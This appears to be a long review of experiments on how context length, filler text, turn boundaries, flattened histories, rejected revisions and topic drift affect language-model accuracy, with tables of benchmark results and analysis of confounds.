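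A model uses earlier tokens through attention. A component called an attention head gives each token a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the evidence has score *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence's share is

*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

Suppose the evidence is one token that scores 10, a near-copy of it scores 9, and an unrelated token scores 0. Then exp(10) is about 22,026, exp(9) is about 8,103, and exp(0) is 1.

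| Other tokens | Sum of their exponentials | Share left for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated | 1,000 | 96% |
| 4 near-copies | 32,412 | 40% |
| 32,000 unrelated | 32,000 | 41% |

Four near-copies take about as much attention as 32,000 unrelated tokens. But added length can still do harm. If the 32,000 unrelated tokens each scored 2 instead of 0, the evidence would get only 9% of the attention. The effect of unrelated text therefore depends on the scores that a real model gives it.

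Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for that code. Liu kept the sentence's position and the total length fixed, and changed only the surrounding filler. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was other secret-code sentences, whose subjects Liu drew at random from 51 nouns.

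Liu measures loss in nats, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct code's probability in the short context to its probability with filler. A loss of 1 nat means the probability fell by a factor of about 2.7. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

| Filler | Median loss in nats | Factor by which the probability fell |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 |
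| Random numbers, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Competing statements, visible | 4.76 | 117 |

Accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when the three kinds of neutral filler were visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when Liu masked them. Masking the random numbers reduced accuracy by 46 percentage points. Competing statements reduced accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Three of the other models also handled neutral filler well, but Liu tested them with filler only up to about 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was an exception, with a loss of 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens, though its accuracy was still 0.91.

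### Competition or an ambiguous question?

Most of the harm came from statements that gave the same subject a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models' average losses were 0.02 to 0.34 nats without such a conflict and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. Statements that shared only the format did little damage. When Liu inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

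A conflicting statement makes the answer ambiguous as well as competing for attention. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another, worded identically, gives it as 7310, even a careful reader could not tell which is right. With *n* rival codes, a reader who divided belief equally among all *n* + 1 codes would lose ln(*n* + 1) nats, or 0.69 nats with one rival. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one rival, about twice as much.

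At 32,000 tokens, the competing filler contained an average of about 50 rivals. Dividing probability equally among the answers would account for about 3.9 of the 4.76 nats of loss that Liu measured. Much of the loss in the longest contexts could therefore have occurred because the question no longer had one identifiable answer. Real conversations also contain contradictions, for instance when a user changes a requirement, but the order of the messages usually shows which statement is current.

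Liu also measured the share of attention the models paid to the evidence in each of 126,473 trials, averaged over the eight attention heads that focused most on the evidence in the short context. The logarithm of 1/*a*\*, where *a*\* is this average share, explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, and the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

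These percentages do not measure how much harm length can do in general. The trials ran from 512 to 2,048 tokens, and length is likely to explain less of the variance over a fourfold range than over a wider one. For the two models that Liu tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained about a third of the variance and length 2 to 3%, but that range is also fourfold.

Attention explained only 2 to 10% in contexts without a conflict, where losses were small. Liu did not change attention directly, so low attention may accompany the errors without causing them.

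### What masking measures

Liu's retrieval results show that masked filler is a poor way to simulate longer input. Filler hurt retrieval considerably when it was masked, but the same text at the same positions did no harm when the model could attend to it. Liu attributes this to the jump in position numbers. Models are trained on text whose positions run without long breaks, while a masked input may leave thousands of empty positions between two sentences.

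To mask filler on MMLU, Liu deleted it and advanced the position numbers by the same amount, after verifying on Llama that this matched explicit masking. The model then reads no more tokens than in the short prompt, so the experiment changes the distance between tokens but not their number.

Du and colleagues' figures also count against masking as a pure test of length. Llama's performance fell more with masked tokens than with visible spaces on all four tasks, and more than with essays on GSM8K and HumanEval. If masking only removed distraction, it should never do more harm than visible filler of the same length. Du and colleagues link the drop to a bias toward certain positions that models acquire in training, which is close to Liu's explanation.

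Liu goes further and calls the masked condition the only remaining evidence for a pure length effect, but this overlooks the essays. They are ordinary visible prose, unrelated to the questions, and adding 7,500 tokens of them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21.4 points. Some of that loss may come from distraction or distance, but the objection to masking does not apply to it. Adding spaces before the evidence also lowered performance without any masking.

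The whitespace result holds in Liu's tests too. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked and 36.0% when it was visible whitespace. Whitespace did not cause this drop at 2,048 tokens. Whitespace is therefore also a poor control, since at 4,096 tokens it hurt this model much more than the same amount of neutral text.

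Neither paper settles how length affects reasoning. Liu's evidence that neutral text does little harm to performance comes from models of at most 3 billion parameters on one synthetic retrieval task, in which the question repeats the wording of the evidence. Liu also replicated the masking test on MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter model, but tried visible neutral text there only up to about 4,000 tokens. Du and colleagues tested longer inputs and several tasks, but their open models are also small by current standards and date from 2024.

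### Harder problems and larger models

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before olympiad mathematics problems. Each problem was complete in itself, so the models had nothing to retrieve from the plays. The five models tested write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives their accuracy on 400 problems and the average length of their reasoning.

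| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after plays | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models did worse, though each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller losses are uncertain on their own. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the results ranged from no change for Gemini to a drop from 78.3 to 57.6 for gpt-oss-120b.

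Shakespeare's plays neither resemble an olympiad problem nor contradict it, so competition for attention is a less obvious explanation here than in Liu's task. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the scores hardly changed, going from 64.0 to 63.5 for gpt-oss-120b and from 67.8 to 68.0 for Qwen3.5-27B. The lemmas and proofs were closer to the problem's topic, but they did not contain competing facts about it.

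Shorter reasoning was part of the problem. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly complete reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of filler in the context. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the filler made the model stop sooner. With more filler, it also used fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often introduce a further check.

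Restoring the length of the reasoning did not fully restore accuracy. After further training on problems with irrelevant context, Olmo-3-7B wrote 2,869 tokens on a mathematics test without filler and 2,806 with 32,000 tokens of filler, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Rodionov and colleagues also had two models recheck solutions they had written with the plays in the context. Gemma's accuracy rose to 68.3% when the plays were still in the context and to 71.8% when they were removed. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference was less than a percentage point.

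These experiments are the best evidence here that many visible, neutral tokens can harm reasoning in larger models. But Rodionov and colleagues did not compare the plays with random words or a repeated sentence, so the loss may depend on the filler being real prose. In repeated runs on 30 of the problems, the loss occurred mainly on those of medium and high difficulty.

An easier test gave a different result. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on GSM8K school arithmetic problems, varying the filler, the context length and the problem's position. With the problem at the end of 64,000 tokens of similar solved problems, every model scored between 90% and 100%. These problems may be too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy that the same length would cause on harder work.

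The problem's position made a large difference for some models. MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% when the problem was in the middle of the same filler, but with unrelated news and encyclopedia text it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Most of the newer models did well when the filler around the target problem consisted of solved problems. When it consisted of unanswered questions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points with the target in the middle.

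Filler made of unanswered questions changes the request as well as the position, because the model may answer the wrong question. Among the five models in the first round, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler question, compared with 22% at the end. Repeating the problem at the end of 8,000-token inputs brought all nine models within 4 points of their normal end-position score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "positional" effect may partly be interference from other questions.

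Neutral text could also lower scores, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell 30 points when the problem was in the middle of 64,000 tokens of it. Zhang and colleagues used only 50 problems per condition, so smaller differences are unreliable. They also moved the entire problem, including the question, so their design cannot show what happens when the evidence is far away but the question stays at the end, as in most conversations.

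In studies of logic problems, the effects of length and difficulty can be mistaken for each other. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on questions at several proof depths. At the shallowest depth, models scored 99.1% with a median of 133 tokens of context and 85.5% with a median of 2,604.

In an initial regression, length accounted for almost the entire effect, and depth had no significant effect. When each problem had the same context length at every depth, both had an effect, with coefficients of −0.36 for depth and −0.54 for length. The longer contexts presumably contain more facts and rules in the same form, so the length effect could include competition from them.

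### Context rot in mixed conditions

Chroma popularized the term "context rot" in a 2025 report. It tested 18 models, mainly by hiding one sentence in a long text and asking about it. Performance fell as the text got longer, and fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The sentence's position made no notable difference in this task.

Two differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with Liu's finding that neutral text does little harm. Liu's question repeats the exact words of the evidence, which makes the evidence easy to find. Chroma's hidden sentences also matched the topic of the surrounding text. For example, it hid writing advice in a collection of essays that often gave such advice, so a longer text probably contained more passages that resembled the answer. Chroma had checked that no other passage answered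 the question, but a passage can distract the model without answering the question.

Two of Chroma's other tests confirm that the filler's content matters at a given length. Adding one near-match, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate, reduced performance, and adding four reduced it further. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved performance across all 18 models. Shuffling doesn't change the words or the topic, so the text's coherence must have hurt performance, though Chroma offers no firm explanation of why.

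Chroma also used LongMemEval, which consists of questions about a user's past chats. It compared full histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens, and all the models did better on the extracts. The full histories add length, other topics, many more turns and sometimes misleading near-matches, and they require the model to find the relevant parts, so the gap measures the combined effect of these differences.

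Some of the loss also came from caution. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to one question that the history did not contain the necessary dates, although it did. In another test, models had to copy a long list of repeated words exactly. Their accuracy fell as the list grew, but longer lists also required longer answers, which have more places for an error.

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes a trimming test that comes closer to an ordinary working conversation. In this benchmark, a simulated user asks for a website and then for changes to it over ten turns. The context can exceed 100,000 tokens because the model keeps writing code. Wu and colleagues reran 12 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 under different token limits and measured how many requested features worked.

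| Condition | Features that worked |
|---|---|
| Ten turns, limit of 30,000 tokens | 42.0% |
| Ten turns, limit of 20,000 tokens | 44.6% |
| Ten turns, limit of 10,000 tokens | 47.8% |
| One message, limit of 30,000 tokens | 76.1% |

A stricter limit helped a little, which suggests that length did some harm. But Wu and colleagues describe the limit as a smaller context window in their discussion and as a limit on generated output in the caption to their results, where they report that it cut off 88% of outputs at 10,000 tokens. If the caption is right, the limit also left the model with unfinished code from earlier turns. If the discussion is right, trimming still removed the model's own replies, because the software drops the oldest replies first and always keeps the user's instructions. Either way, the limit changed the model's own replies in the context as well as the token count.

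The harm from length could be larger than the 5.8-point gain. If the length limit applied to each reply, nine earlier replies of 10,000 tokens would still put 90,000 tokens in the context. The sample is also small, with 426 checks from only 12 conversations.

Models differed in how well they handled long contexts. DeepSeek-R1, like Claude, did well in early turns and dropped sharply in later ones. Across all 100 conversations, it completed 24.7% of the features over ten turns, compared with 60.0% when it received all the requests in one message. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped better, and Gemini completed 75.0% of the features over ten turns, compared with 57.2% in one message. For Gemini, any harm from the long context was smaller than the benefit of building the site in steps.

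## Adding turns without changing the task

Extra tokens can lower a score even when everything is in one message, so a longer conversation may do worse for that reason alone. To test whether turn boundaries also lower scores, an experimenter needs conversations that make the same request but differ in their turns. The experimenter can either flatten a conversation, which removes the turn boundaries but keeps the text, or insert turns that add no requirements.

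### What else flattening changes

Suppose a user writes that a ticket costs $12. The model asks how many tickets the user needs, and the user says five and asks for the total. The table shows what comes before each piece of text in the model's input, first when the exchange is formatted as a conversation and then when it is flattened into one user message.

| Text | Before it in the conversation | Before it when flattened |
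|---|---|---|
| A ticket costs $12. | A marker that opens a user message | The same marker, a sentence of instructions and the ordinary word "User" |
| How many do you need? | Markers that close the user's message and open a reply | The ordinary word "Assistant" |
| Five. What is the total? | Markers that close the reply and open a user message | The ordinary word "User" |
| The answer, which the model now writes | Markers that close the user's message and open a reply | The same markers |

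Flattening removes turns and also moves the model's question into the user's message. The label "Assistant" still identifies the speaker, but any user could have typed it, and a model may give a quoted reply more or less weight than one marked as its own.

The flattened version also needs an instruction that explains what the transcript is and which part to answer. Two teams that word this instruction differently may get different results from the same conversation. Chat models learn from conversations in their own template and have probably seen far fewer transcripts pasted into a user message. This unfamiliar format could lower the score, or raise it by avoiding bad patterns the model has learned for late turns. With reasoning models, a flattened history may also contain earlier reasoning that a chat interface would have removed.

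Merging only the user's messages is a different manipulation because it also deletes the model's replies. CONCAT merges shards this way, and *DailySafe* (2026), a safety benchmark of everyday conversations with text and images, merges whole user messages. Across ten recent models, merging changed the safety score by between -2.7 points (GPT-6 Sol) and +6.5 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash), and four models did slightly worse. Removing turn boundaries, replies and tokens together therefore made little difference to most of these models, though their separate effects may have canceled out.

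### The same history in two formats

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. The models answered each question either alone or after answering one to four lead-in questions. In one example, the user asks how vehicle taxation has evolved in the United Kingdom, then what the current policies are, and finally which two additional documents a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The final question is complete in itself, so the added turns don't change how the task is disclosed, as they do in the sharded conversations.

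The factual score combines precision, the share of the answer's statements that a reference answer supports, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the answer covers. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

| Model | Precision, alone | Precision, in turns | Recall, alone | Recall, in turns | Factual score, alone | Factual score, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.2 | 29.2 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
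| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3 | 24.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.8 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.9 | 17.8 | 43.5 | 44.3 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 35.3 | 18.4 | 18.7 |

The factual score fell in 12 of the 13 models, but recall rose in eight of them while precision fell in all 13. Most models still gave the required facts but added more material. A statement that the reference neither supports nor contradicts lowers precision even if it is true, so wordiness accounts for part of the decline. Laban and colleagues saw something similar in sharded conversations, where final answers tended to be 20 to 300% longer than answers to a single message.

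Chen, Huang and colleagues then pasted the whole history into one message as text. This flattened version got a higher factual score than either the same history in turns or the question asked alone. Its answers also used fewer tokens per correct fact, but they contradicted the reference more often.

The researchers conclude that the multi-turn format makes a model cautious and wordy. Their result is good evidence that the text of the history did not itself lower the factual score, since the same text raised it in another format. It is weaker evidence about the effect of turn boundaries, because removing them also changed who the replies were attributed to, the wrapper around the text and how familiar the format was.

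In another test, the researchers took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well and changed the content of the previous turn. When that turn contained false information related to the question, factual scores fell and contradictions rose, whether the conversation was presented as separate turns or flattened into a user message. A false statement can evidently do harm even when it isn't marked as coming from the model.

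By contrast, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that three Qwen models did about 6 to 8% better on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, when they received the history as ordinary chat messages rather than inside a single user message. Both formats contained the same history, including the intermediate reasoning and tool outputs.

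The two results may be compatible. In *KnowMT-Bench*, the final question can stand alone, so a format that leads the model to rely less on the history could help. In a tool-calling task, the model needs the history to know which calls it has made and what they returned, so relying on it less could hurt. Neither study tests this explanation, but the opposite signs are evidence against a single boundary effect that holds for every task.

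The tool-calling comparison comes closest to changing only the turn boundaries while keeping every word the same, but it still moves the model's text into the user's message. A reply normally separates two user messages, so merging them means either deleting the reply or attributing it to the user. An experimenter could avoid this by splitting the user's text into consecutive messages with no reply between them, although some chat templates reject such input. To measure how much weight a model gives each speaker, the experimenter would instead keep the number of turns fixed and move one sentence from a user message to a reply.

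### Unrelated turns before a complete request

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* instead adds turns to an already complete task by converting a single programming request into three. In the "expansion" version of one task, the user first asks for a function that runs system commands without arguments, then asks for it to support one argument, and finally any number of arguments. The score is the percentage of programs that pass both the correctness and security tests.

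In a control called MT-Random, the researchers replaced the first two requests with requests from unrelated programming tasks and kept the target task for the third turn. MT-Random sequences had about 566 tokens, compared with 277 in the expansion version. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% when given the task alone, 58% in MT-Random and 38.7% in the expansion version. Results for five other models were similar, though some open models declined a little. Qwen3-8B lost about 6% in MT-Random, compared with 12% in expansion and 8% in a version where the user revises earlier requests.

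Two extra turns, more tokens, a change of topic and the model's own earlier replies together did not measurably reduce o4-mini's performance. This is stronger evidence than the flattening results that turn boundaries do not generally degrade performance, because such an effect would be hidden only if another change happened to offset it. But the contexts were short, with a few hundred tokens of instructions plus two programs, so the result cannot show what unrelated turns do after 50,000 tokens.

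The table gives the scores for the other control, the long prompt that joins all three related requests.

| Model | Original request | One long message | Three turns | Share of the loss already present in the long message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 56.8 | 51.8 | 38.7 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.5 | 49.8 | 38.9 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5 | 49.6 | 36.4 | 18% |

The more complicated wording therefore explains roughly a fifth to a quarter of the loss. The rest appears only when the model has to answer the first two requests before it sees the third. The MT-Random results make turn boundaries an unlikely cause. The remaining possible causes are receiving related requests one at a time and the programs the model wrote in response to them.

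Scoring may also contribute. For expansion tasks, the researchers joined the code from all three turns before running the tests, so faulty code from an early turn could make a correct final program fail. This can't happen when the task is given in a single message, because there is no earlier code.

The researchers also rewrote 50 of the tasks as longer expansions.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 10 turns |
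|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 |

With 50 tasks, a two-point difference amounts to one program. The scores fall as turns increase, but each added turn also brings an intermediate request and another program from the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of turn boundaries.

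### Clarifications and rejected changes

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted turns into sharded conversations. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks adapted from Laban and colleagues, with 104 on tool calls, 100 on code, 107 on database queries and 103 on arithmetic. They ran eight models in the main comparison, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Llama-3.1-8B.

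In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the user wants to know the total cost. The user reveals the facts one message at a time. Once the model knows the number of bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

- Original goes straight on to the weight and the price. The answer is $300.
- Neutral first inserts two questions, about how the number of bags enters the calculation and why it matters. The answer is still $300.
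- Retained first inserts a proposal that the chef bought two bags, followed by a message that tells the model to ignore the revision. The answer is still $300.
- Revised inserts the same proposal, but the user accepts it. The answer becomes $150.

The model replies to every inserted message, but the grader scores only the last reply. This removes the advantage that repeated attempts gave to the earlier sharded conversations.

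These conversations have four single-message controls. One states the original task in full, and another states the revised task directly. The other two state the original task and add the proposal, then one rejects the proposal and the other accepts it. The table gives average accuracy over the eight models.

| Condition | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.73 | 55.43 |
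| Two neutral questions added | Not tested | 51.00 |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.21 | 47.37 |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.11 | 49.88 |
| Revised task stated directly | 90.85 | Not tested |

Spreading the task over turns lowered scores by 36.30 points, about 40% of the single-message score and almost the same proportion as in the first sharding experiments. The neutral questions lowered scores by a further 4.43 points. Compared with Original, scores fell by 8.06 points with a rejected proposal and by 5.55 with an accepted one. The revised tasks were hardly any harder in themselves, since models scored 90.85% when they received the revised facts directly.

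The largest of these losses has the same mixture of causes as the original sharding result. On database queries, five of the eight models also scored either 42.06% or 42.99% in Original, or 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Models of such different strength would rarely score so close together by chance, which suggests a problem with the setup. Some of the tasks may be impossible in their split form, or the grader may be missing correct answers. The output limits, by contrast, favored the conversations, where models could write up to 4,096 tokens per reply, compared with only 1,000 in the single-message conditions.

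### What the neutral questions add

The added questions create two more turns without changing the task or its answer, but the 4.43-point loss may not be due to turn count alone. The questions also add tokens and two more replies, and they push the early facts further from the end of the conversation. In the onion task, the model has to explain how the number of bags enters the calculation before it knows the weight or the price. This may lead it to make an assumption about the missing facts, and that assumption then stays in the context.

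The average scores for each kind of task, calculated here from the individual models' scores, make a uniform loss of performance per turn even less likely.

| Task | One message | Original | Neutral | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 31.8 |
| Tool calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |

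Neutral questions lowered scores by 12 points on code but did not lower them on database queries. Three models lost between 22 and 31 points on code, and those losses make up more than half of the 4.43-point average loss. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on code with the neutral questions but only to 81% with a rejected proposal. Both conditions insert two user messages, so the extra turns cannot explain the difference, and the content of the questions must have mattered. In the code tasks, the inserted messages always concern the function's name, and a program that gives the function the wrong name fails, but Chen, Chen and colleagues do not establish whether this is the reason.

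Rejected proposals can also lower accuracy without extra turns. Adding the proposal and its rejection to a single message lowered accuracy by 7.52 points, close to the 8.06 points lost in the conversation. Relative to the starting score, the loss was larger in the conversation (14.5%) than in the single message (8.2%). But Retained and Neutral add the same number of turns, and their scores differ by 3.63 points, or about 7%. On that comparison, a rejected change lowers accuracy by roughly the same proportion in one message as in several.

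The errors support this reading. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and GPT-5.6-Luna had to work out how much more Jairus earns when each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected it, but the model used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. Across ten models, 748 answers were right in Original but wrong in Retained, and 446 of these (60%) contained the rejected content. This figure probably overestimates how often the models acted on that content, because the automatic check also covers explanations and code comments, where a model might mention a proposal only to dismiss it.

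### Repeating the inserted turns

To see whether the harm accumulates, Chen, Chen and colleagues inserted up to four blocks of two messages each. Every rejection block proposed a new value for the same requirement, so they used only the 372 tasks with four different proposals. The table gives average accuracy for four smaller models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

| Blocks added | Neutral questions | Rejected proposals |
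|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.58 | 47.58 |
| 1 | 43.95 | 32.19 |
| 2 | 41.53 | 27.08 |
| 3 | 40.12 | 25.87 |
| 4 | 39.45 | 26.81 |

Adding eight user messages lowered scores by 8.13 points when the messages were neutral and by 20.77 points when they proposed and rejected changes. Because the number of turns was the same in both cases, turn count cannot explain the 12.64-point difference. It could explain at most the 8.13-point drop, which also includes any effect of the added tokens and replies.

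The losses also shrink with each block. With neutral questions, the loss was 3.63 points in the first block, then 2.42, 1.41 and 0.67. If every boundary did as much harm as the first, the losses over four blocks would total about 14.5 points. Six other models showed the same general pattern, and their largest drop, averaged over all conditions, came after the first block.

Another test on all 414 tasks placed the neutral questions after the user had clearly rejected or accepted a change. The task stayed the same, but four blocks of questions lowered the four models' accuracy by another 2.72 points after a rejection and 3.50 after an acceptance.

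### Training on conversations

If models do badly in late turns partly because their training included few of them, training on conversations should help. *TurnWise* tests this with conversations in which every user message is a complete request on a related topic. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports history and then asks for a commentator's description of the winning play in a championship. The last request also exists as a single-message prompt, so the user gives the full request in one message in both conditions. The earlier replies come from GPT-4 and are the same for every model tested.

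GPT-4.1 judges a model's answer at the end of the conversation against the same model's answer to the request alone. A win rate below 50% means the conversation made the answer worse. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, and Qwen3-8B won 53.2%. The judge's preferences are not the same as correctness, and the win rate is not corrected for answer length, so late answers could lose partly because they are shorter or longer.

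The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on synthetic conversations of two to eight user turns. They generated paraphrases of an existing prompt, or questions related to it, and placed these before it as earlier turns. Fine-tuning on 10,000 such conversations raised the win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it from 35.0% to 44.2% with 20,000 conversations. Some of these came from a second method in which a model also plays the user. In a separate comparison with GPT-4's single-message answers, win rates fell as conversations got longer. Training raised them at every turn and made the decline less steep.

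Part of the improvement was unrelated to turns. As a control, the researchers cut the same training conversations after one, two or four user turns. The table shows the win rate against the model's own single-message answers, for 10,000 added conversations from the two methods combined.

| Longest training conversation | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | 30.1 | 35.0 |
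| 1 turn | 40.2 | 38.9 |
| 2 turns | 43.5 | 41.6 |
| 4 turns | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| 8 turns | 41.9 | 40.9 |

One-turn data produced most of the gain from fine-tuning, so the model mainly benefited from more chat examples of any kind. A second turn added about three points with either method, and longer conversations added little or nothing more. The model may have needed to learn what a turn boundary looks like rather than how to handle a long history, but the differences are small and the researchers report individual runs.

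Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations built from existing prompts also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.7 to 61.4. Preference tuning left the score almost unchanged.

Training on Intent-Eval conversations reduced the harm from neutral turns but not from rejected proposals. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave a frozen copy of each model the complete task in one message, then trained a second copy, which read the whole conversation, to match the frozen copy's predictions. Average accuracy across the four kinds of conversation rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. The drop in accuracy from four blocks of neutral questions shrank from 8.13 points to 3.63, while the drop from four rejected proposals grew from 20.77 points to 25.40. The trained models started from a higher score and still outperformed the untrained ones in both cases, but they had not learned to disregard proposals the user had rejected.

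## Changing the topic of the earlier conversation

In Intent-Eval, proposals that the user later rejected did more harm than the same number of neutral questions, so the effect of an earlier turn depends on its content. Turns can also differ in topic. Experiments give little support to the idea that the most distant topics do the most harm, partly because "topic" covers several different things.

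### Three changes that count as drift

A conversation can drift in three ways before the user sends the question that a researcher will score:

- The subject can change, as when a user moves from tax law to cooking. The kind of request may stay the same, for instance a factual question each time.
- The type of task can change. A user has the model label film reviews as positive or negative, then gives it an algebra problem.
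- What the user wants can change. A user asks for a restaurant in New York and then decides on Brooklyn. The subject and the task stay the same, but an earlier statement no longer holds.

Earlier turns on a different subject may do no more than distract the model. Earlier turns on a different task also give it a pattern of answering to follow, and a changed request leaves outdated information in the context.

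*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes a request as a function (finding a restaurant) with arguments (the city and the cuisine). The user can reveal an argument ("I am vegan"), revise one (New York to Brooklyn) or switch the function (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). In this design, a switch carries some arguments over to the new task, so the earlier conversation stays relevant. A switch from film reviews to algebra would carry nothing over, so results for one kind of switch may not apply to the other.

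### How to measure topical distance

The simplest way to measure a topic change is to label whether the earlier turns belong to the same task as the scored question. This label is easy to check, but it treats all switches alike, and most switches change several things at once. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, therefore label each task on three axes: whether it includes an image, whether it requires reasoning, and what form the answer takes.

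Embedding similarity gives a graded measure of topic change and works well for changes of subject. It can miss a change in what the user wants. For example, "a table in New York" and "a table in Brooklyn" are close in meaning, even if only one is still what the user wants. It also detects changes in the type of task poorly, because a request to summarize an article and a request to translate it share nearly all their text.

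A third approach measures what the history does to the model's answer. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, define a model's sensitivity to a switch as

τ = average of log [ P(*r*\* | *u*) / P(*r*\* | *u*, *h*) ]

Here *u* is the final user message, *h* is the history, and *r*\* is the reply the model gives without the history. The logarithm is zero if the history doesn't change the probability of that reply, and about 0.69 if the history halves it.

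This measure can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so a developer could apply it to live conversations. But it responds to changes in wording as well as in substance. The largest value in the main results, 31.5, came from Llama-2-7B answering algebra questions after six other algebra questions, so the topic had not changed. Accuracy changed by only 1.4%. The examples probably taught the model a different answer format, which made its original wording very unlikely. The measure therefore shows how much a history disturbs a reply, but not how distant or harmful the history is. It also requires token probabilities, which Gupta and colleagues could not obtain for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

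### The first task-switch experiments

Gupta and colleagues ran the first controlled study of task switches, with five datasets and 15 switches. The datasets cover news summaries, questions about tweets, the sentiment of film reviews, and MMLU questions on abstract algebra and on human aging. Each history consists of turns from one task, and the scored question comes from another. They set the history's length in turns, using six for the main results, and put the datasets' reference answers in the history instead of the model's own.

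The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on algebra questions, compared with asking them with no conversation history. The researchers asked four chatbots to rank the other tasks by similarity to algebra. Three gave the same ranking, and the rows follow it from most to least similar.

| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +32.9 |
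| Questions about tweets | −14.1 | −7.6 | −12.3 | −8.5 |
| News summaries | −10.4 | −7.6 | −19.3 | −22.6 |
| Film reviews | +1.8 | −9.2 | −13.1 | +12.2 |

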